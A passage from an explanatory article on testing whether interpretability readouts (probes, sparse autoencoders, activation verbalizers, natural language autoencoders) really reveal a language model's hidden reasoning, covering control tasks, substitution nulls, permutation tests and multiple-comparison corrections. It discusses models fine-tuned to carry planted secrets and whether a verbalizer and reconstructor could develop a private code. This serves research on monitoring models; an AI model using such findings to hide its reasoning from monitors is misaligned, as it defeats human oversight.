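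A strong predictor can make the test too hard for some claims. The Coconut model may well calculate 30 and 40 on the way to Carmen's 70, even though any good reader could write down the same numbers. As with random networks, a tie between the predictor and the readout removes the evidence for the claim without refuting it. To make progress, the researcher needs problems on which a good reader and a good readout would give different answers.

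### Problems that separate the two

The gain formula shows why ordinary problems are uninformative. If a text-only predictor already gives the correct trace a probability of 0.95, even a perfect readout can add only log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits. If the text-only predictor gives the trace a probability of 0.05 and the readout raises it to 0.8, the gain is 4 bits.

Wrong answers are the easiest source of such problems. In the Bailey problem, a competent reader would write 40, then 60, but the model answered 140. The reader wouldn't have predicted a readout that showed the model adding 100 and 40. However, anyone who sees the answer 140 can guess that the model added, so the researcher must either hide the answer from both predictors or show it to both. Mistakes can also be predictable. If the model usually adds when a problem mentions money received, a text-only predictor trained on the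 model's past errors will learn the habit. The predictor should be trained on those errors, because finding a habit that is obvious from past answers doesn't require a readout.

Problems with several valid solutions also work. Someone could reach Carmen's 70 by pairing each crossword with a sudoku: 10 + 5 = 15, 3 × 15 = 45, then 5 × 5 = 25 for the other sudokus, and 45 + 25 = 70. Few readers would predict 15, 45, 25, so a readout showing those numbers would be much more interesting than one showing 30 and 40. The researcher would still need separate evidence that the model had taken this route, for example from altered prompts like those Dilgren and Wiegreffe used, because an unusual trace might just be a decoder error.

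A third option is to test on prompts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that detect which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about the capability in question 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text baselines, one using short word sequences and the other using a separate model's sentence embeddings. This test rules out shallow shortcuts better than one on ordinary requests would. However, neither baseline could reason about the request, and a full language model trained on the same labels might have matched the probes.

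Matched pairs make shortcuts even less useful. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) paired questions that use the same evidence but need different answers, and gave credit only when a predictor got both right. As expected, a classifier that saw only the evidence solved none of the 49 pairs. A readout from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B solved 21, which is less than half but more than any of the three text baselines solved. Taking the model's own highest-scoring answer solved only 4. This last comparison is the most relevant to hidden reasoning because it suggests that the activations contained distinctions that the model's answers didn't reflect.

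All of these methods make it harder, but not impossible, to predict the decoded reasoning from the prompt alone. Under the information argument, a text-only predictor with unlimited compute would still match one that reads the activations, but this assumes a single model with fixed weights. If the same prompt goes through several models with different weights, the activations can differ, and they then contain information that the prompt lacks.

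*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word, were given the same text. A verbalizer trained only on the original model produced a different description for each copy. Text inversion can't explain the differences, because the text was identical. Someone who knew the three words but not which copy was running could guess the right word with a probability of at most one third, so a perfect readout would gain log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, over any text-only predictor.

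But planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning tends to leave the activations with concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator only has to look for something out of place. In their natural examples, an ordinary part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and the tools almost never stated that connection. Li and colleagues suggest a test that needs no planted secret. A researcher would collect questions that the target model and the verbalizer answer differently, then check whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations.

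## What the decoder can produce on its own

An input-only predictor measures how much of a readout could be obtained from the prompt alone, but some of the readout may also come from the decoder itself. A probe may memorize its training examples, and a verbalizer is a language model that can do arithmetic and fill in likely details. To measure the decoder's contribution, researchers keep it and remove or replace what it is supposed to read.

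### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained the same probe on a real task, such as part-of-speech tagging, and on a "control task" with made-up labels.

1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. For each word, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely.
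3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. "Cat" might always count as an adverb.
4. Train the probe to predict the random tags from the same activations, and test it on new sentences.

The network had no reason to learn these tags, so the probe can do well only by recognizing each word from its activation and memorizing the tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

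selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

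All four probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could also learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and more than tripled the selectivity. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs during training, lowered the large probe's selectivity slightly, to 4.1.

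Selectivity can also reveal a difference that a comparison with random weights misses. With the large probe, ELMo's second layer scored 97.0% and an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings scored 97.1%, so the trained layer seemed to add nothing. But selectivity was 8.8 for the trained layer and 1.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied less on recognizing individual words when it used the trained layer.

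Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best model for such a task memorizes each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. This is probably because activations contain the word's identity, which is all a control task requires, so a probe can score well partly because it reads activations well. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be cautious about a probe, but it doesn't prove that the results came from the probe rather than the activations.

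*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorizes needs many examples before it predicts well, and sending the labels for those examples takes more bits, even if the probe's final accuracy is high. With this measure, researchers don't have to tune the probe's size by hand the way Hewitt and Liang did. Control tasks are still standard, though, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents them as the baseline for probes.

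*Refit the Probe* (2026) applied the idea to reasoning tasks in which a network must track a changing state, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. As a control, it gave each sequence the whole series of labels from another sequence. On the odd-or-even task, where guessing gives 50%, control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached nearly 100%. The real probes had therefore learned more than which labels are common at each position. But the control is a weak test of memorization. If the test sequences are new, nothing memorized from the training sequences can help, so even an enormous probe would score about 50%. Hewitt and Liang's control is a stronger test because the same words reappear in the test sentences.

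In problems like Carmen's, the numbers recur, so a suitable control task would be a random multiplication table in which 10 × 3 is always 45, say, and 5 × 8 is always 20. If a probe can learn to produce 45 from Carmen's activations about as easily as 30, it is probably detecting the 10 and the 3 and doing the lookup itself. The probes in Shalev Merin's experiments, which could read arbitrary functions of two digits almost perfectly, would presumably have learned the random table about as easily as the real one. The logit lens doesn't need this control because it isn't trained and so can't memorize anything.

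### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so there are none to randomize. Heap and colleagues randomized the transformer and trained the autoencoder normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept a trained transformer and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each latent. Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder at random directions in one version and froze the encoder in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The main experiments used layer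 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and autoencoders with 73,728 latents.

| Measure | Fully trained | With frozen parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, GPT-4o mini writes and checks descriptions of the latents, in the same kind of automated test that Heap and colleagues used. The concept test uses the single best latent to classify text by a concept such as a review's sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. The editing test replaces the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model's outputs now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

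These results are less damaging than they look, because the frozen scores seem to come from the soft-frozen version, which still learns substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length. When the decoder was completely frozen, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training the directions matters for both measures. It made no difference to concept recognition at one setting, where the completely frozen decoder and the fully trained autoencoder both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

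They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation mixed about 20 of 3,200 features, and the autoencoders had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

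In the equal-frequency test, the paper counts a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction is above 0.8. By nearly the same standard, every direction in a soft-frozen autoencoder still matches its random starting point, so the good scores of those autoencoders are harder to dismiss.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. TopK's results support that reading, since at least one design can find the true features under favourable conditions. Someone who reports a latent that is active whenever a model multiplies should run the same search on an autoencoder with frozen random directions and report how good its best latent is.

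### Substituting the activations

To measure how much a verbalizer's own knowledge contributes, a researcher can leave the question unchanged and substitute something else for the activation.

This is easy to do with the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues. The oracle's prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, followed by the researcher's question. At an early layer of the oracle, the researcher rescales the target model's activation to the size of the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, then adds the two. Suppose the researcher asks which results the target model has calculated so far in the Carmen problem. There are four useful substitutions.

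| In place of Carmen's activations | What a correct-looking 30, 40, 70 would mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only the placeholders | The oracle guessed from the question and its own training |
| Random noise of the same size | Any input in that position is enough to prompt the answer |
| Activations from an unrelated problem, such as Terry's yogurt | The oracle gives typical answers for school arithmetic |
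| Activations from a version where each crossword takes 12 minutes | The oracle detects the topic but not the particular steps |

The correct steps for the last substitution are 36, 40 and 76, so a good readout should change two of its three numbers and keep the 40. The researcher should run each substitution on many problems and collect several answers per problem, because verbalizers usually sample words at random. The researcher should then use the highest-scoring substitute as the null and report the margin over it.

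Noise is probably the easiest of these nulls to beat, since it is unlike anything the verbalizer was trained on and may only produce gibberish. The closely related problem is the hardest, but even a verbalizer that beats it could be recovering 12 and 3 from the activations and multiplying them itself. These tests therefore don't replace the comparison with text inversion.

Some verbalizers do pass tests of this kind. In the experiment with three fine-tuned copies of a model, each hinting at a different secret word, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the verbalizer named another copy's word at no more than 2.8% of positions.

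*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar check, in which the verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B mentioned "book" in 40% of its descriptions of models with some other secret word. "Song" also appeared for many of the wrong models. If the researchers had tested only the model whose secret was "book", they would have credited the verbalizer for a word it often produces regardless of the secret. The equivalent check for arithmetic is to count how often the verbalizer gives 30 for problems whose answer is not 30.

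A researcher can also keep the activation and change the verbalizer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same activations to an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder, and their descriptions shared only a minority of concepts. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an activation contains more than a short description can cover. But the choice of verbalizer has a large effect on what a researcher reads.

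### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues built three versions of a dataset called PersonaQA to separate a verbalizer's knowledge from the target model's. The dataset contains invented people with six attributes each, including a country and a favourite food, drink and sport. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then used verbalizers without that training to look for the facts in the target model's activations.

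In the original version, each person's attributes fit the associations of their name. LIT, the verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations, named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for an ordinary Llama without activations. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers from activations of the model trained on the shuffled facts even matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones. LIT was apparently guessing from the names, so its lead over Llama in the original version may not show that it was reading what the target had learned.

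The third version, PersonaQA-Fantasy, uses made-up attributes as well as made-up people. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned them. Both LIT and Patchscopes, the verbalizer that needs no training, scored zero on all six attributes.

The facts may still have been present in the activations, because a language model is unlikely to produce an invented word it has never encountered, even if the activation clearly points to it. Li and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer on a larger set of fantasy facts with at most ten possible values per attribute. LIT's accuracy ranged from 15% to 33%, depending on the attribute, when the activations came from a target that had also learned such facts. It still scored between 12% and 45% when the target had never learned any of them, although a faithful verbalizer should then have scored about as well as guessing.

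Averaged over the six attributes, LIT answered correctly 24% of the time when the target had learned the facts and 27% when it hadn't. Guessing among ten values would be correct about 10% of the time. So most of LIT's correct answers seem to have come from its own training, and whether the target had learned the facts made no visible difference.

Secret words like "tree" and "book" are much easier for a verbalizer than fantasy facts because they are already in its vocabulary. The numbers 30 and 40 are too, so a verbalizer that decodes arithmetic is unlikely to fail for lack of words. The greater risk is that it will output a familiar number that the target never computed. Li and colleagues tested only models of about 8 billion parameters, so larger verbalizers may behave differently.

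### How a natural language autoencoder is trained

LIT and activation oracles learn mostly from questions with known answers, but nobody has such answers for a model's private reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by rewarding descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt.

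They start with two copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and the reconstructor tries to recover *h* from *z* alone. Training minimizes the average squared error

L = E ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²

where R(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. Without preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense, so training has two stages.

In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and writes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The researchers fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

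The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. It generates several descriptions of each activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions receive higher rewards. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start model helps keep the text readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always gives the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. This fraction was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

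To choose how strongly to insert the activation into the verbalizer, they ran the warm start with the correct descriptions and again with randomized ones, then picked the strength that gave the largest gap in final loss. With randomized descriptions, the verbalizer can learn only what descriptions usually look like, so the gap estimates how much more it learns from the activations. This gap would be a good baseline to report for any verbalizer.

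The training objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even its words to have their ordinary meaning, since the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

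### Informative descriptions with false details

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) evaluated the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They used another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the judge.

In the suffix-selection test, the judge saw only a description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. In a separate test, the judge split each description into claims and compared them with the source text.

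| Target model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims contradicted or unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions were therefore very informative even though at least three quarters of their checkable claims had no support. According to one source text, Jonn Hart was a stage name and the singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was about somebody's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two resemble "Grizzell". A false detail can still carry information about the activation, and training rewards false details that do.

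Knowing the topic is often enough to choose between ten continuations, so Lek and colleagues also ran a stricter test with what they call hard negatives. These are descriptions of a closely related text that has a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to the question of who lent the book. The score is

log [ *p*(correct answer | matching description) / *p*(correct answer | hard negative) ]

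A description that says only that someone lent a book would score zero. This version of the closely related substitution swaps the finished descriptions instead of the activations.

For this test, Lek and colleagues used three autoencoders that they had trained themselves with Anthropic's method. All three scored well above zero. With no description, the judge was at chance, or 50%. Late in training, a matching description raised the probability of the correct answer to the equivalent of 68% to 82%, depending on the model, and a hard negative lowered it to between 8% and 20%. On the logarithmic scale, most of the score comes from the drop caused by the wrong description. This is partly because going from 50% to certainty can add only log 2, or about 0.69, while a misleading description can lower the log probability without limit.

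A claim that the source text doesn't support may still be true of the model's computation. The judge compared claims only with the text, and Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation and predictions of future text. If a description of Carmen's activations mentioned a newspaper, the judge would mark it as unsupported, even though the model may well associate crosswords with newspapers. Conversely, a description could correctly mention 8 sudokus even if the model had ignored them. The table shows how often the tool is wrong about things that are easy to check. Those errors are still a good reason to be wary of its other claims, unless there is reason to think it is more reliable about hidden computation than about the text.

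It is unclear whether more training reduces false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. In the three models that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

An initialization study that Lek and colleagues cite shows how little good reconstruction guarantees. The researchers trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, but for one of them they asked Claude to write false descriptions for the warm start. At the end of training, 99.3% of this autoencoder's statements were implausible, meaning that they weren't true of the text. Yet it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, against 70% for an autoencoder with an ordinary warm start. (The ordinary one wasn't very accurate either, with 92.4% of its statements implausible.)

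A probable explanation is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true details. Even when asked to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which covers that last word, explained 67% of the variance. The study used one small model and less data than Anthropic did. A more encouraging result was that when the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. The training can remove text that stays the same regardless of the activation, but false statements that vary with the activation can survive.

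### How the tools' builders respond

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss these false claims, which they call confabulations, and recommend reading the descriptions for themes. The description of one passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

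They also argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, they found that it sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. An activation oracle that is asked whether the user seems Russian could guess the answer from the question, but the autoencoder had no such hint. Comparing the five conversations also works as a substitution test, since a verbalizer that was prone to mentioning Russian would have done so in all of them.

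This is a good defence of natural language autoencoders as a source of hypotheses, but it is less helpful for decoded reasoning, because a reasoning trace consists of details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would trust a statement like "the model is adding up times for puzzles" but advise treating one like "the model has reached 30" with suspicion. They tested this advice only on claims about the input text, and they acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains.

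Lek and colleagues point out that the usual reward depends only on the average of all the activations that fit a description, so a description can rule out half of the possibilities without increasing the reward if the average stays the same. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise, so ruling out possibilities does help. Its descriptions were about as useful as the usual method's and had a smaller share of unsupported claims for all three models (72% against 84% for Qwen, for example, and 61% against 78% for Gemma), though most of the claims were still unsupported.

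In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to reconstruct the source text from a single activation, without showing it any question, and another to answer questions using only that reconstruction. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, their best version scored 62% on questions about the text, compared with 49% for the best earlier method and 42% for an activation oracle. However, the model that graded these answers also supplied the training rewards, which may have inflated the score. More than a third of the reconstructions were also highly repetitive.

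The method of Zhao and colleagues openly performs text inversion, and its training rewards recovering the prompt rather than the model's reasoning about it. The second model, which answers the questions, can still use its own knowledge, but the intermediate text shows where an answer came from. If the reconstruction of Carmen's problem contains 10 minutes and 3 crosswords but no 30, and the final answer includes 30, the second model did the multiplication.

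## Shuffled data and permutation tests

Shuffling breaks only the link that the claim depends on, leaving the model and the readout unchanged. Swapping Terry's yogurt trace into Carmen's problem did this once. A permutation test does it hundreds or thousands of times across a whole dataset and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. With a fixed readout like the logit lens, a researcher who shuffles traces can decode the activations once and rerun only the scoring, so the test needs very little compute.

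### What to shuffle

| What the researcher shuffles | Null hypothesis | In the Carmen problem |
|---|---|---|
| A probe's training labels | The activations tell the probe nothing about the labels | Carmen's activations get the label 60 instead of 30, and the researcher retrains the probe |
| The pairing of traces with problems | The decoded steps fit their own problem's trace no better than another problem's | The search looks for 60, 15, 75 |
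| The order of the steps | The steps appear in an order unrelated to the calculation | The search looks for 70, 30, 40 |
| The input tokens | The readout depends on which words and numbers are in the question, not on their arrangement | Carmen solves 8 crosswords and 3 sudokus |

Shuffling labels detects when a probe scores well because it overfits or because one label is very common. It is a weaker check on memorization than Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, whose random labels follow a rule the probe can learn.

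A single problem can never give strong evidence about the order of steps, because a random order passes too often. Carmen's 70 has to come after 30 and 40, but those two can come in either order, so two of the six possible orders fit the calculation and a random order passes a third of the time. Terry's steps form a chain (60, then 15, then 75), so a random order passes one time in six. The researcher therefore has to pool many problems. It is also safer to keep the final step in place and shuffle only the earlier ones. The last vector often shows the answer that the model is about to give, and a readout could beat the order shuffle for that reason alone. Carmen's problem can't be used in this version of the test, because both orders of its earlier steps are correct.

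Shuffling the input means running the model again on a changed question. Scrambling all the words produces text unlike anything in the training data, so the steps would probably disappear however the model normally arrives at them. Swapping the 3 and the 8 is a better test because the question still makes sense and contains the same numbers, but the correct steps are now 80, 15 and 95. If the lens still showed 30 and 40, it would be picking up the model's tendency to associate those values with the numbers in the question, rather than the calculation.

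### Which traces can trade places

A permutation test is valid only if the shuffled items are exchangeable, meaning that every arrangement would be equally likely under the null hypothesis. When a researcher shuffles traces between problems, only the property under test should make a problem's own trace easier to find than one from another problem.

The traces should have the same number of steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a gold trace for 99% of the two-step problems that their GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, but for only 38% of the five-step ones. A short trace is easier to find because fewer numbers have to match, so a null that mixed lengths would compare traces that are not equally easy to find.

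Length can distort other measurements too. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) tracked how activations move while models write out their reasoning. It measured directness, the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the length of the path. In a random walk of *n* steps, the distance grows like √*n* and the path like *n*, so directness falls as the walk gets longer. Harder problems at first seemed to have less direct paths, but models also write more about them. After Gjølbye and colleagues removed the effect of length, harder problems had more direct paths in all three kinds of problem they studied.

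Traces with the same number of steps can still differ in structure. Carmen's adds two products, while Terry's multiplies, divides and multiplies again. Ideally, a permutation test would swap Carmen's trace only with traces from problems that use the same template and numbers of a similar size. Closer matching rules out more rival explanations but leaves fewer traces to swap.

A permutation test has to keep related prompts together when it shuffles. Suppose a dataset of 200 prompts contains only 20 problems, each in 10 wordings. If the lens shows 30 for one wording of Carmen's problem, it will probably show 30 for the other nine, so the dataset is closer to 20 independent tests than to 200. If the researcher shuffles all 200 traces separately, the shuffled scores vary too little and the test gives too many false positives. The researcher can avoid this by shuffling in blocks, so that all ten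 wordings of Carmen's problem get the traces from Terry's problem. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found a similar failure in studies of the striatum, where the standard test treated related trials as independent.

On average, a random shuffle leaves one trace paired with its own problem. The researcher should keep shuffles with such matches, because the test treats the real pairing as one of the possible shuffles.

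### Calculating the p-value

The formula is the same as for random networks, except that *B* is now the number of shuffles: p = (*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1), where *b* is the number of shuffles that matched or beat the real score. People often leave out the 1s and report *b*/*B*. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives, even though *b*/*B* is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a shuffle matches or beats the real score.

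If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is just one more random draw, so *b* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B (ignoring ties). Each value has a probability of 1/(B + 1). A researcher who declares a result significant whenever *b*/B is at most α will therefore get a false positive with probability

(⌊Bα⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, this is 2/21, or about 9.5%. Adding the 1s brings it back to 5% or less.

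The error matters most when someone runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have *b* = 0 and an apparent p-value of zero. The usual corrections for multiple tests can't remove these, because zero passes any threshold.

Here is an invented example of the full calculation. A researcher has 200 problems with three-step traces, and the lens finds the gold trace in 120 of them. The researcher shuffles the traces among the problems 999 times and repeats the search each time. The shuffled scores average 14, and the highest is 27. None reaches 120, so

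p = (1 + 0) / (999 + 1) = 0.001

This is the lowest p-value that 999 shuffles can give, and a real score of 40 would have produced it too. The margin over the null, 120 − 14 = 106 problems (53 percentage points), is more informative.

### When the researcher picks the best layer

Suppose, in another invented example, that the researcher studies an ordinary language model with 24 layers and applies the lens to each one. The lens does best at layer 17, where it finds the gold trace in 31 of the 200 problems. The shuffled scores at that layer average 20, and 8 of the 999 are 31 or higher. This gives p = 9/1000 = 0.009, which looks like good evidence.

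But the researcher chose layer 17 because it had the highest score. As with random networks, each shuffle has to go through all 24 layers and keep its own highest score. These scores average 27, and 140 of them reach 31, so the correct p-value is 141/1000 = 0.141. A search this wide would find something equally good about one time in seven by luck. (Each shuffle should use the same swapped traces at every layer, so that neighbouring layers stay as similar as they are in the real data.)

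The problem grows with the size of the search. Searching 24 layers and 6 positions takes 144 tests, which at a threshold of 0.05 give 7.2 false positives on average when there is nothing to find. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be over 99.9%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. With 999 shuffles no result could pass, since the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and the researcher would need at least 2,879 shuffles. Comparing the best real score with the best score from each shuffle avoids this, because it turns the whole search into a single test.

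The search also includes anything the researcher tried and dropped, such as other prompts, a different number of top tokens or another rule for matching steps. The researcher should repeat those choices for each shuffle. If some depended on judgement and can't be repeated, the researcher can make them on one half of the problems and run the test on the other half.

A famous example of an uncorrected search is an fMRI scan of a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, divided the scan into 8,064 small volumes (voxels) and tested whether each was more active when the salmon was shown photographs than when it was not. Sixteen voxels passed a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster in the brain cavity. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a threshold of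 0.25.

In a journal article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues describe two kinds of correction. Controlling the family-wise error rate limits the chance of even one false positive, while controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. A claim that a trace appears somewhere in the network needs the stricter family-wise control, because a single false positive would be enough to support it. Someone who only wants a list of layers to study further could control the false discovery rate instead. Bennett and colleagues also note that the Bonferroni correction is often too strict for brain scans because neighbouring voxels behave alike. Neighbouring layers also behave alike, which is another reason to prefer the shuffled best scores.

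Even when the best layer is better than chance, its score will usually be too high, because the researcher chose it for a score that was partly due to luck. Testing that layer on new problems gives a fairer estimate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a version of the salmon scan for language models. The researchers gave 300 film-review sentences to a BERT with random weights and tested whether the main components of each layer's activations correlated with the sentences' sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level without correction for multiple tests. The paper calls this the easy case because such a correction would remove them. Correction wouldn't help with the paper's sentiment probes, which did better than guessing but no better than probes on random networks.

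### Accepting an answer from any layer

Some evaluations of verbalizers count a case as correct if any of many attempts succeeds. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced the verbalizer that Li and colleagues later compared with the bare prompt in *Patchscopes*. In one experiment, they replaced the x in a prompt such as "The largest city in x" with the activation for a subject such as "United States". They tried every layer as the insertion point and counted the case as correct if "New York City" appeared in the first 20 tokens of any output. They compared this method with a linear probe that made only one prediction per case.

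Patchscopes did significantly better than the probe on six of the twelve tasks, but the scoring rule probably helped more on some tasks than on others. When the task was to say whether a substance is a solid, a liquid or a gas, Patchscopes scored 92% and the probe 74%. GPT-J, the model in this experiment, has 28 layers, and 28 short passages about a substance would probably often include the right one of those three words by luck. Luck is much less likely to explain the results for naming a company's chief executive, where the scores were 48% and 5%. (The probe had a different disadvantage on that task because it could only choose among names in a small training set.) To measure the effect of the rule, a researcher could insert the activation for a different substance or company, search all the layers in the same way, and count how often the original answer still appeared.

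Another experiment in the paper allowed a much wider search. It used two-step questions, such as who is the current chief executive of the company that created Visual Basic Script. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took an activation from the end of the company's description, inserted it earlier in the question, and counted the question as correct if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer. The model, Vicuna 13B, has 40 layers, so each question had up to 1,600 attempts. This method got 50% of 46 questions right, compared with 20% for the model's ordinary answers and 36% when they asked it to think step by step. Those baselines had one attempt each, and the step-by-step version had only 20 tokens for both its reasoning and its answer.

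Ghandeharioun and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, not a rival to step-by-step reasoning, and say they used their knowledge of how the questions were built. The result shows that at least one insertion produces the right answer in half of the cases. It is weak evidence that the model had identified the company and only failed to use it, because nobody knows how often 1,600 insertions of an unrelated activation would succeed. Choosing one pair of layers on some questions and testing it on others would remove most of the doubt.

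### Finding gold traces in latent thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's comparison of gold traces with borrowed ones is a small-scale version of the pairing shuffle. Their search first checks that the trace's final result is in the lens's top ten at the position where the model gives its answer. It then works backwards through the latent thoughts, looking for each step's input numbers, which must appear earlier than that step's result. The trace counts as found only if the search locates every step.

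This search found a gold trace in 65% to 93% of correct answers, against 2% to 8% for the best of five borrowed traces. Giving the null five attempts is fair because most problems also have several gold traces (the median is five). For the GPT-2 Coconut model, the search found the original gold trace in 54% of correct answers. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search take numbers from the question raised it to 93%.

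The 65% is the most convincing of these figures. The search had to find all the numbers in the latent thoughts, and it still succeeded far more often than it did with borrowed traces, where it could use numbers from the question. The other three models scored much lower under this stricter rule, so the evidence for them is mostly intermediate results.

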